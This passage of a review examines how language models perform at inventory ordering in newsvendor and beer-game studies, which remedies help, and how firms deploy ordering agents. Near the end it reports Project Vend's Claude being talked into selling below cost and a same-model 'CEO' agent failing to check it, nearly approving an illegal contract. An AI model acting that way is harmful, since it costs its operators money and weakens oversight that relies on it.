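| The base version instead of the tuned one | Fine-tuning |
| No mean demand in the prompt, compared with a version that states it | Attention to numbers in the prompt |
| A calculator and the correct critical fractile | Failed arithmetic |
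| A temperature close to zero | Randomness |

More than one change might help because the causes can combine. For example, a model might calculate the wrong quantity and then move it toward the middle for the sake of balance. Asking for the critical fractile, the calculated quantity and the final order as three separate answers would show which step introduces the error.

Testing directly whether the errors come from human text would require changing the training data. Researchers could search OLMo's pretraining data for advice about balancing surplus and shortage, remove those passages, and train a small model on the rest. They would train a second model on the same data with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed instead. If the first model's orders were closer to the optimum than the second's, and the difference held up over several training runs, the removed passages would be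 at least part of the cause of the errors.

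## Which remedies work: prompts, shared information, order limits or training?

A firm can reduce an ordering error without knowing its cause. Researchers have tried giving models the formula for the best order, changing their instructions, sharing information between stages of the supply chain, capping spending, and training a model on simulated games. The formula can correct newsvendor orders almost completely, but only if the model can apply it. In the beer game, training one small model cut its average cost by 40%. A spending cap made that model's costs about as predictable as training did, but saved less.

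### Giving the model the formula

In two experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the model the newsvendor formula, F(q*) = (p − c) / p, and explained how to calculate F for uniform demand. The model still had to work out the critical fractile and convert it into an order quantity. Experiment 2 kept the original demand range of 1 to 300 wodgets, and Experiment 3 raised it to 901 to 1,200.

The table shows average orders in Experiment 3 with uniform demand. Schweitzer and Cachon tested the students in the table at the same demand level, a year after those students had a class on the optimal rule.

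| Who ordered | Cost 3 (best: 1,125) | Error in units | Cost 9 (best: 975) | Error in units | Gap between the two orders (best: 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught students | 1,093 | −32 | 1,022 | +47 | 71 |
| GPT-4 | 1,112 | −13 | 980 | +5 | 132 |
| GPT-4o | 1,126 | +1 | 976 | +1 | 150 |
| LLaMA-8B | 1,002 | −123 | 1,001 | +26 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues report these errors as percentages of the best order, which makes them look small because the orders are large. LLaMA-8B's low-margin order is 26 units too high, which is 2.6% of the best order here but would be 34% in the original experiment. Its high-margin error of 123 units costs about 304 francs a round, which is 3% of the attainable profit here but would be 30% with the original demand.

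LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,001 units of each product, so it did not respond to cost even when given the formula. GPT-4 made 88% of the needed change and GPT-4o made all of it, compared with 5% each when they had no formula and demand was low. The higher demand may have helped a little, since taught students made 30% of the needed change when demand was low and 47% when it was high, but it is unlikely to explain most of the models' improvement.

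With normally distributed demand, GPT-4o's orders were within one unit of the best quantity for both products. GPT-4 ordered 14 units too few of the high-margin product and 8 too many of the low-margin one. LLaMA-8B ordered slightly more of the low-margin product than of the high-margin one.

Experiment 2 changed only the prompt, so it should be the better test of the formula, but Liu and colleagues report only how the errors changed over the 15 rounds. With the formula, GPT-4's low-margin error under uniform demand grew by 1.2 units a round, or about 17 units over the game, compared with 0.8 units a round without it. GPT-4o's error hardly changed in three of the four conditions, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that it adopted the best order immediately. But a constant error of 90 units would also give a flat trend, so the evidence that GPT-4o did so comes mainly from Experiment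 3 and the model's written calculations.

The formula may not stop demand chasing either. In one half of the high-margin game, GPT-4o's last error explained at least 96% of the variation in its order changes, although those changes may have been tiny.

A formula is also of little use without a demand distribution. For lognormal demand, the prompt told the models to use the distribution's "specific characteristics" but gave no way to calculate F. GPT-4 identified the gap and gave hypothetical answers, while LLaMA-8B treated demand as normally distributed. Most firms would have to estimate the distribution from past sales before they could use the formula.

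### Asking for more careful thought

Zhao and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked models to imitate slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "System 2" thinking. Qwen-2.5's anchor factor fell from 0.70 to 0.255 when the goal mentioned profit, and from 0.74 to 0.245 when it mentioned losses. On the wodget scale, where the best order is 225, its average order rose from about 171 to 206. The expected profit it gave up fell from about 58 francs a round to 7.

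These results are for a high-margin product, so a prompt that only encouraged larger orders would have looked just as good. On a low-margin product, that prompt would make the error worse. Testing the actual prompt on both products would show whether it improves the calculation or only raises the order.

*Socratic Iterative Reasoning* (Boussioux, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompting method that requires more human effort. A person guides the model through a structured dialogue and refines the instructions over repeated attempts. In 36-week beer games, the resulting agents had lower total costs and steadier orders than unaided GPT-4o, especially at the distributor and factory.

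Boussioux and colleagues also tried two common alternatives. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step, gave only limited guidance. Retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, worked poorly because the model did not use the documents well. So the content of the guidance seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning or reading. Some of the gain may also come from the human guide's knowledge of supply chains, and a firm would need someone with that knowledge.

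More guidance can also backfire. Bini and colleagues tried to correct biases in twelve models, released between 2022 and 2024, that they had tested on psychology questions. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce the biases. Adding a summary of known human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29%.

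Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another possibility is that the summary described how people typically choose and the models copied those choices. Bini and colleagues tested the two longer prompts on only three questions, all about attitudes to risk, so the 29% figure may not apply to other decisions.

The four-step procedure would be a poor choice for an ordering agent in any case. It has the model use a concave utility function, under which each extra franc matters less than the one before. A newsvendor who followed it would be risk-averse and order less than the profit-maximising quantity. The newsvendor formula avoids this problem because it doesn't require the model to choose an attitude to risk.

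### A new wording of the goal

Long and colleagues changed the objective of the beer game from minimizing total costs to minimizing "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs". They report large savings for older models and a negligible effect on newer ones, but their detailed results also show large changes for some newer models. The table gives average costs in the 20-week game and how each remedy changed them.

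| Remedy | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,093 | $2,142 | $2,080 | $728 |
| Reworded goal | −44% | +22% | −15% | +70% |
| Current customer demand | −38% | −18% | −25% | −7% |
| Spending cap | −39% | −25% | −41% | −3% |
| Current demand and spending cap | not tested | −25% | −49% | −10% |

The new wording raised Qwen's average cost from $728 to $1,236. It may help a weak model by including both kinds of cost in the prompt, but "weighted average" does not specify the weights. A firm that tuned its prompt on an old model and kept it after upgrading could lose part of the upgrade's benefit.

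Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. In 25-week games, GPT-5 mini's costs had a standard deviation of 45% of the mean. If its 20-week games were equally variable, the average costs of two sets of 30 games would often differ by about $250 by chance. Its 18% saving from seeing current demand was $377, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Qwen's savings of 3% and 7% were only $20 and $50.

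### Sharing information between stages

Long and colleagues added a central "orchestrator", an agent that sees the whole supply chain and shares selected information but places no orders. When it shared the current week's customer demand, which normally only the retailer sees, average costs fell for all four models in the table.

Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, to $2,171, almost the same as GPT-5 mini's cost without help. The more advanced models did worse with the extra history than with current demand alone.

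Long and colleagues suggest that the history distracted the stronger models, but they didn't test this. The volatility analysis may also have been misleading, because for several weeks after the jump in customer demand, a five-week history contains both the old and the new level. This makes demand look unstable after it has settled.

Sharing stock levels has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents information about their partners, Qwen-2.5's bullwhip ratios fell from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7, but even the lower ratios are very high.

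GPT-4o's ratio fell to nearly zero, meaning that the upstream agent's orders hardly varied compared with those it received, as would happen if it had settled on a fixed quantity. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to agents copying their partners' actions, but copying a partner's changing orders would produce a ratio near one. A fixed order could be sensible or very costly, depending on its size, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether sharing information helped GPT-4o.

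Jiang and colleagues measured costs as well. They showed each agent the stock and backlog at all four stages, with these results.

| Model at every stage | Cost without sharing | Cost with sharing | Change in cost | Change in median order variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 | −22% | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 | −9% | −10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 | −16% | −23% |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 | −27% | −14% |

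The drops in variance are similar to those among students in the two-university replication, where the medians fell by 36% and 14%. Upgrading the model reduced costs at least as much as sharing information did. In both model families, a chain of reasoning agents without shared information had lower costs than a chain of basic agents with shared information.

However, Jiang and colleagues changed the agents' instructions as well as the information they received. They told agents without shared information to decide solely from their own position, and agents with it to "make globally optimal decisions". Agents also stopped lowering their own costs at the supply chain's expense when information was shared, but the new instruction alone could explain that. Testing shared information with the old instruction would separate the two effects.

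Sharing did not cure neglect of the supply line, which remained in every line-up even though agents could now see their partners' stock.

Long and colleagues found that sharing information about stock levels or goods in the pipeline had limited benefits and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This result weakens the idea that their agents overlooked outstanding orders only because the prompt omitted them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* reports a similar result for GPT-4, whose distributor and factory orders became more erratic when stock levels were shared. The studies used different models, prompts and demand patterns, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A firm would have to test each piece of information with the model it plans to use.

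Full transparency may also be unrealistic, because companies rarely want to show their stock to everyone in the chain. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) let only two neighboring stages share information. They tested each of the three possible pairs with DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B. Order variance fell in every case. They describe the benefits as comparable to those of full sharing, but their reported tests compare sharing with no sharing, so the tests don't establish that sharing within one pair works as well as sharing across the whole chain.

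They also substituted stronger models for two Llama agents that shared information. The chain's orders became about as steady as those of a chain run entirely by Qwen. This is more encouraging than the earlier finding that one stronger agent upstream can raise the whole chain's costs. But that earlier test had only one stronger agent and no shared information, so the better result could come from the second agent, the sharing or both.

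### Capping what an agent can spend

A spending cap blocks orders that exceed the agent's remaining budget, without changing the model or the information it receives. It is meant to stop panic buying, in which an agent that has run out of stock places a huge order and its supplier then does the same. Long and colleagues found that the cap cut costs by 3% to 41% in the 20-week game. For Llama 4 Maverick, the standard deviation of costs also fell from 46% to 37% of the mean.

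An order cap and current demand data together reduced Qwen's average cost to $652, 80% below the mean for student teams and 62% below their median. With both remedies, GPT-5 mini's cost fell to $1,596, 8% below the student median. Almost all of that saving came from the cap, since adding demand data saved only another $12.

The effect of a spending cap depends heavily on where it is set. In their 25-week tests, Long and colleagues limited spending to twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases in that game, so an agent can order 368 in total if the limit applies to each agent and counts cases. Setting this limit in advance requires knowing total demand for the whole period, which a real firm would have to forecast. If the forecast were too low, the cap could block orders when demand rose.

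A cap on total spending also does little until an agent has used up most of its budget, so one very large order in week 6 might still go through. A separate limit on each order would probably catch more sudden mistakes, although Long and colleagues did not compare the two.

Caps are less useful for the newsvendor problem, where the right limit depends on the margin. For an agent that always ordered 175 low-margin wodgets, a cap of 100 would turn a loss into an average profit of 100 francs a round, compared with a maximum of 112.5. But choosing that cap would take most of the calculation needed to find the best order. The same cap on the high-margin product would block the best order of 225.

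### Training a model on simulated supply chains

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated beer games. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and then becomes more likely to repeat those that worked well. The version that rewards low costs for the whole chain works as follows:

1. Four copies of the model play a group of complete games. Each copy runs one stage and sees only its own position.
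2. A program adds up the cost of all four stages in each game. The reward is this total with a minus sign, so cheaper games have higher rewards.
3. The program compares each game's reward with the rest of the group. The result is called the advantage:

   advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

4. Training makes the replies in games with a positive advantage more likely, and those in games with a negative advantage less likely.
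5. The updated model plays a new group of games, and the process repeats.

Suppose four games cost $800, $1,000, $1,200 and $2,000. The average is $1,250 and the standard deviation is about $456. Each game's advantage is the amount by which its cost falls below the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.99, +0.55, +0.11 and −1.65. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the decisions in the $800 game and less likely to repeat those in the $2,000 game. It does not require worked examples of correct orders.

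In step 4, the training program tries to maximize

average of (advantage × log probability of the reply) − β × distance from the original model.

The last term penalizes changing the model too much at once, and β sets the strength of the penalty. All four stages share one model, so training at the factory stage also changes how the retailer orders. After training, four copies of the model run the supply chain, each with information about only its own stage.

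Whole-chain rewards give every decision in the $800 game the same credit, including any bad ones. Long and colleagues therefore also tried rewards based on costs from the current week onward, and rewards based on each stage's own costs. Combining the two worked best, and their published results use this version. It compares each order with orders from the same stage in the same week of other games, counting only that stage's costs from that week onward.

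The published improvement therefore did not come from rewarding low whole-chain cost, although Long and colleagues often describe it that way. When they trained a separate model for each stage on its own costs, extreme orders remained and average costs were higher than without training. They conclude that training needs cost information from the whole chain, but the successful version also rewarded each stage for its own costs. The clearer difference is that it trained one model on the experience of all four stages, so that model learned from four times as many decisions per game.

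The next table compares the successful training with a spending cap on the untrained model, over 30 games of 25 weeks.

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Most expensive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Training cut the average cost by 40% and the cost of the most expensive game by 52%. It also reduced agent bullwhip. Across all 30 games in Long and colleagues' plot, the middle half of each week's orders at each stage were nearly identical, which voting over repeated samples had not achieved. Some orders were still large. Long and colleagues present a maximum order below 100 cases as a success, but customers in this game never bought more than 8 cases a week.

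The cap and training each halved the relative spread of costs, and the cap did nearly as well as training on the most expensive game. Training's extra benefit came mostly in the ordinary games, which suggests that the model had learned to order better and not just to avoid very high costs. Adding the cap to the trained model improved results only slightly.

In training, demand varied randomly around a stable average of between 5 and 20 cases, whereas the test used the standard game's jump from 4 to 8, so the trained model was not simply repeating a memorized answer. But the test had the same four stages and the same kinds of cost and delay as the training. Long and colleagues trained only one small model and did not compare it with a base-stock policy, which might have cost less still. Firms also can't train closed models such as GPT-5 in this way, because they can't access the models' parameters.

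### Better decisions or smaller losses?

A remedy repairs a decision if the agent then responds correctly to what should affect its order, such as the margin or the goods already on the way. Lower costs alone do not show this, because a cap on orders can lower costs while the agent keeps requesting the wrong quantity.

| Remedy | Main error it affects | Does it repair the decision? |
|---|---|---|
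| Newsvendor formula | Weak response to cost | Yes for GPT-4o, mostly for GPT-4, no for LLaMA-8B |
| Reflection prompt | Ordering too little of a high-margin product | Unknown without a low-margin test |
| Shared stock levels | Bullwhip effect | Only partly, since agents still underweight the supply line |
| Spending cap | Very large orders | No, it limits the damage |
| Training on pooled games | High costs and agent bullwhip | Probably, within the beer game |

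The last answer is only "probably" because a model could also steady its orders just by reacting less to every shortage, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the typhoon study. To find out what Qwen learned, researchers could estimate how much weight it gives to stock and to the supply line before and after training. They could also lengthen the delivery delay, which would be more likely to cause problems for a model that had only learned to order cautiously than for one that kept track of what it had ordered.

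## What do the results imply for letting AI place orders?

The results favor splitting the work. A language model can collect facts and detect missing deliveries, an ordinary program can calculate the order, and a person can still improve the result by making the final decision. However, most of the evidence comes from simulations with small or older models, and companies have published little about which ordering decisions they delegate to AI.

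### What companies delegate

An ordering agent can have one of three levels of authority. It can recommend an order for a person to approve, place routine orders within set limits, or place every order alone.

In November 2026, GrubMarket, a US food distributor that also sells software, announced an agent with the lowest level of authority. It drafts purchase orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before they create the order (EconoTimes, *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders*, 2026). The agent seems to replace typing more than judgment. The title of iTnews' *Metcash exploring agentic AI to automate retail ordering* indicates that Metcash, an Australian wholesaler, is at an earlier stage.

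DoorDash, the delivery company, comes closest to ordering within limits. Software from Atomic, a Boston startup, automates 90% of purchasing for its DashMart locations, and employees handle the exceptions it flags, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026). But automatic ordering doesn't require a language model. DoorDash has used forecasting and replenishment software from another supplier, Relex, since 2022, according to Retail TouchPoints' *DoorDash Deploys Supply Chain Solutions to Support Scaling of First-Party Fulfillment* (2025). So the 90% figure doesn't show that a language model chooses the quantities, or whether the quantities are good.

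Trade publications describe broader ambitions. *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers agents moving from recommending products to managing inventory. *Multi-agent AI systems are taking over supply chain execution* (Daws, 2026) describes a shift from forecasting dashboards to groups of agents that act on their own. *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, 'smart' shopping* (Gross, 2026) reports that retailers discussed AI for their supply chains on second-quarter earnings calls. "AI" in such statements can mean anything from a sales forecast to an agent that spends money.

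Savings figures from software vendors are unproven, because the vendor usually chooses which products and period to compare. Comparing similar shops with and without the software over the same weeks would give a better figure.

Having staff review unusual orders protects a firm against strange orders but not against a consistent bias. GPT-4 ordered about 175 low-margin wodgets when the best order was 75. Because demand could reach 300, an order of 175 looks normal, and a filter for unusually large orders would not catch it.

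### Four ways to place one order

Baek and colleagues used InventoryBench to compare four ways of combining a language model with a standard ordering rule. The case of an H&M strap top with three lost shipments shows how they differ. By period 10, the records listed 936 units as on their way, but only 390 were actually coming. Demand averaged about 230 units a period.

**The rule alone.** The rule counted all 936 units, which was more than its target, so it ordered nothing.

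**The model alone.** The model reads the same records and chooses a quantity, without a calculated figure to compare it with.

In this setup, the rule advises the model, which decides how much to order. The prompt includes the rule's recommendation and explains its assumptions, including that the rule can't detect lost orders. In one case, the rule recommended ordering 0 units, but Gemini 3 Flash treated the missing shipments as lost, calculated a shortfall of about 300 units and ordered 210.

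When the rule calculates the order from the model's forecasts of demand, its variability and the delivery time, the model cannot correct the stock records. Gemini's shortfall of 300 implies a target of about 690 units, which the rule would compare with 936 and still order nothing. To get an order of 210, the model would have to inflate its forecast until the target reached 1,146.

The table shows Gemini's average scores, where 1 would mean meeting all demand with nothing left over. The two middle columns separate cases with reliable deliveries from cases where a quarter of orders never arrive.

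| Arrangement | Reliable deliveries | Some orders lost | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.445 |
| Model alone | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.494 |
| Model advised by the rule | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.538 |
| Rule fed by the model's estimates | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.501 |

(The text of the paper gives 0.218 for the last arrangement when orders go missing, but its detailed results and its overall score both imply about 0.24.)

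For a firm with dependable suppliers, the model is therefore most useful as a forecaster and the rule should calculate the order, even though a different arrangement is best overall. When the records are wrong, someone or something has to be able to overrule the calculation.

Letting the model choose the final quantity also makes orders less responsive to cost. As the critical fractile rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods with leftovers rose by 13 percentage points under the rule alone, by 9 to 11 points when the rule used a model's estimates, and by only 4 to 7 points when the model made the decision with the rule's advice.

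The benefit of combining a language model with the rule also depends on the model. The rule's advice raised Grok 4.1 Fast's score by 0.055 but GPT-5 Mini's by only 0.001. Baek and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini tends to ignore the advice.

A fifth arrangement, which Baek and colleagues did not test, might work better than any of these. The model would correct the stock records, and the rule would then calculate the order. With 390 units on the way and a target of 690, the rule would order 300, or less if its cap on order size applied.

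### Leaving the calculation to a solver

Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, designed a system for small businesses whose managers know their shop but not inventory theory. It works in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5 mini, questions the manager and fills in a table of twelve facts, such as storage cost, delivery time and whether customers wait when a product runs out. If an answer is missing or contradicts an earlier one, the model asks again.
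2. A solver searches for a good ordering policy. It simulates many versions of an (s, S) rule, which orders enough to reach S units whenever stock plus supply line falls to s, and trains a neural network as an alternative.
3. A language model explains the chosen policy and answers questions about it.

In 70 simulated businesses, this system's costs were 32.1% lower on average than those of policies GPT-4o proposed after a similar conversation. It did better in 68 of the 70.

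One of the businesses was a bike repair shop with room for 80 units. GPT-4o acknowledged the limit but recommended ordering up to 80 units whenever stock fell to 89, which is unworkable because the shop can't hold 89. When Duan and colleagues gave it all the facts directly, it recommended ordering up to 65 units when stock fell to 40, which was workable but still not the best rule. Across all 70 businesses, having the complete facts did not significantly improve GPT-4o's policies. Its main problem was therefore calculating the policy rather than understanding the manager.

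Duan and colleagues also report that the advantage grows with delivery time, from 26.8% at one day to 33.8% at seven. These averages come from 15 and 11 businesses, respectively, and the results varied a lot between businesses, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Their results from one 2024 model, working without tools, can't establish their claim that larger models won't close the gap without a solver. GPT-5.6 Sol has since written a near-optimal rule for a difficult inventory problem, so a newer agent might write and run its own solver. Separating conversation from calculation would still make sense, because a firm can test a written rule on thousands of cases before using it.

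The managers in this test were also simulated, by a small language model that Duan and colleagues trained on 1,184 replies from 66 people who played store managers. Real managers may be harder to question. Delivery times were fixed, so the test left out the lost shipments that made the rule fail in InventoryBench.

### Should a person make the final decision?

Teams of people and AI often do no better than the stronger partner alone, according to a meta-analysis that Baek and colleagues cite. Their classroom experiment had a more encouraging result. The 69 participants managed stock for an H&M swimsuit, blazer and pair of trousers. Each person worked under three arrangements, one per product, in random order.

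| Who made the decision | Average score |
|---|---|
| The rule, with no person | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the rule's recommendation | 0.466 |
| The model advised by the rule, with no person | 0.482 |
| The model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People who received the model's advice did better than people who received only the rule's advice, and better than the model alone. Both differences were statistically significant, and Baek and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance.

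Occasional guidance did not help. With it, the average score was slightly lower than the model's own, though the difference could be chance. Someone who can comment only every four periods may notice a problem only after several bad orders have gone out.

People improved on the model's orders partly by accounting for factors it had left out. A quarter of the trouser orders never arrived. The model sometimes used the rule's faulty count, while people ordered more trousers. People also ordered fewer blazers than the model advised in summer and more as autumn approached.

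Baek and colleagues cite a study of four supply-chain companies in which small manual changes to computer forecasts tended to make the forecasts worse, while large changes tended to improve them. A firm could ask its buyers to accept the AI's order when they would change it only slightly, and to intervene when they have information the system doesn't have.

### Did at least 30% to 60% of people gain?

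A higher average doesn't show that any player and the model did better together than either would alone. Weak players might have raised the average by copying the model's advice while strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore counted a gain only if a person with the model's advice would score higher than both the model alone and the same person without the advice.

Nobody played the same product twice, so they couldn't observe this directly. Instead, they compared different groups. Suppose that, without the model's advice, 70 out of 100 people would score 0.5 or less, even after replacing each person's score with the model's own wherever the model's is higher. With advice, only 30 out of 100 score 0.5 or less. At least 40 people must then have moved from below the line to above it. In general, for any score t,

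share who gain ≥ share at or below t without advice − share at or below t with advice.

Baek and colleagues used the t that gives the largest difference for each product.

| Product | Estimated minimum share who gained | 95% interval | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimsuit | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% | 0.048 |
| Blazer | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% | −0.012 |
| Trousers | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% | 0.022 |

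The formula is sound, but estimates from small groups tend to be too high, and each product had only about 21 people per arrangement. Even if advice had made no difference, choosing the most favorable t could produce an apparent minimum of up to about 19% on average. Baek and colleagues point out that all three intervals exclude zero, but this is weak evidence because the largest difference can never be negative and is almost never exactly zero. The swimsuit estimate is well above what luck would produce, but the other two are less convincing.

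The estimate also counts any gain, however small, and sets no upper limit on how many people did worse. For the blazer, the average person did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone. People "without advice" still saw the rule's recommendation and lacked only the model's advice. The participants were volunteers in a class with nothing at stake, so experienced buyers might gain less or more.

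### Agents that ran a real shop

In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, managing its stock and prices. According to the prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model had room for about 30 of each product and should not make orders "excessively larger than this". Such a limit works only if the model follows it, whereas a spending cap enforced in code blocks any order that exceeds the cap.

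The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the model to sell metal cubes far below cost. That was a pricing failure, so we can learn little from the loss about the model's order quantities.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item and use a web browser to compare suppliers. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making promises. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, but so much changed at once that it isn't clear how much the newer models contributed.

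Even then, the agent did not order alone. Anthropic gave it no way to pay, so that a person would check every purchase.

Anthropic published Project Vend's profits and best-selling products but didn't compare orders with demand, so we can't tell whether the agent chased recent sales or ignored goods it had already ordered but not received. Vending-Bench, a simulated business from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, is also a limited test of ordering, because profit depends on prices and choice of products too.

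### One error in many firms

Letting AI place orders could prevent some costly human mistakes. Qwen-3 4B had lower beer game costs than nearly every student team, and most of the models in the typhoon study neglected their supply line less than people do. A firm can also change the orders of every store by correcting an agent's prompt once, which is much quicker than retraining hundreds of buyers.

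The opposing concern is that many firms will use the same model and make the same mistake at the same time. Take again a supplier with ten retailers, whose orders each have a random error with a standard deviation of 50 units. If r is the correlation between any two retailers' errors,

standard deviation of the total error = 50 × √(10 × (1 + 9r)).

This is 158 units when the errors are independent, 371 when their correlation is 0.5 and 500 when all ten retailers make the same error. The supplier would need about three times as much spare stock in the last case as in the first, even though no retailer had become less accurate.

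But people share errors too. Ten sellers who ordered like Schweitzer and Cachon's students would together buy about 590 too many low-margin wodgets, because they would all err in the same direction. Ten sellers using GPT-4 would buy about 1,000 too many. Letting AI place orders would replace one shared bias with another, which could be smaller or larger.

It is unclear how strongly the remaining errors would correlate across firms. Repeated runs of one model can produce quite different orders, which would make firms' errors less alike. Public news could have the opposite effect. In the typhoon study, for example, the storm warning led most of the models to stockpile.

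The newsvendor and beer game studies don't report how closely ordering errors match across separate firms that use the same model. Researchers could test this by giving simulated firms the same news but different sales histories, then calculating the correlation between firms' errors (r) separately for firms that share a model, firms that use different models, and firms with human buyers.

Project Vend is one small example of an AI supervisor sharing the weaknesses of the agent it supervises. Anthropic added a "CEO" agent to oversee the AI shopkeeper and built both on the same model. The CEO approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the January price of a large quantity of onions, both agents were ready to proceed until a person pointed out that US law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes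 the CEO's similar weaknesses to the shared model. A firm that wants an automatic check on orders would probably do better with a different model or an ordinary program.

### Tests to run first

A firm can test for most of the known errors before an agent spends any money. The first three tests below check how the agent responds to costs, how consistent it is, and whether it depends on familiar wording. The other two check whether it neglects the supply line and whether it chases demand.

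| Test | What to change | What the order should do |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the cost | The unit cost, with demand unchanged | Move about as far as the best order moves |
| Repeat the run | Nothing | Stay within a range chosen in advance |
| Disguise the problem | The product, currency and unit of measurement | Stay the same once converted back |
| Move the stock | Shift 50 units from the shelf to a delivery that is due soon | Stay about the same |
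| Add an odd week | One unusually high sale in a long, stable history | Barely change |

The cost test needs both high-margin and low-margin products. If demand is spread evenly from 0 to 300, the optimal orders at critical fractiles of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 are 30, 75, 150, 225 and 270. An agent whose orders rise only from 170 to 185 across that range has made about 6% of the needed change, even though its order for one of the products may look very good.

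A few repeated runs can easily miss rare failures. If an agent places a disastrous order in 5% of runs, 30 runs have a 79% chance of including at least one such order, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. Each run should last a whole season, because differences between runs tend to grow over time.

Disguising the problem matters most when a vendor demonstrates an agent on a textbook exercise, which the model may have seen in training. An easy check is to change the unit from boxes of ten to single items. The number ordered should become ten times as large, so that the quantity of goods stays the same.

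The firm can then test the agent on its past sales. Duan and colleagues recommend such backtesting, followed by a gradual rollout. Sales records understate demand in weeks when the product ran out, so a backtest that treats recorded sales as demand will favor agents that order too little. The firm should exclude those weeks or estimate the missing demand.

After that, the agent can run alongside the existing system without placing orders. It can then order a few products while the existing system keeps ordering similar ones for comparison. The firm should repeat the tests whenever the model or prompt changes, since even rewording the goal can raise costs.
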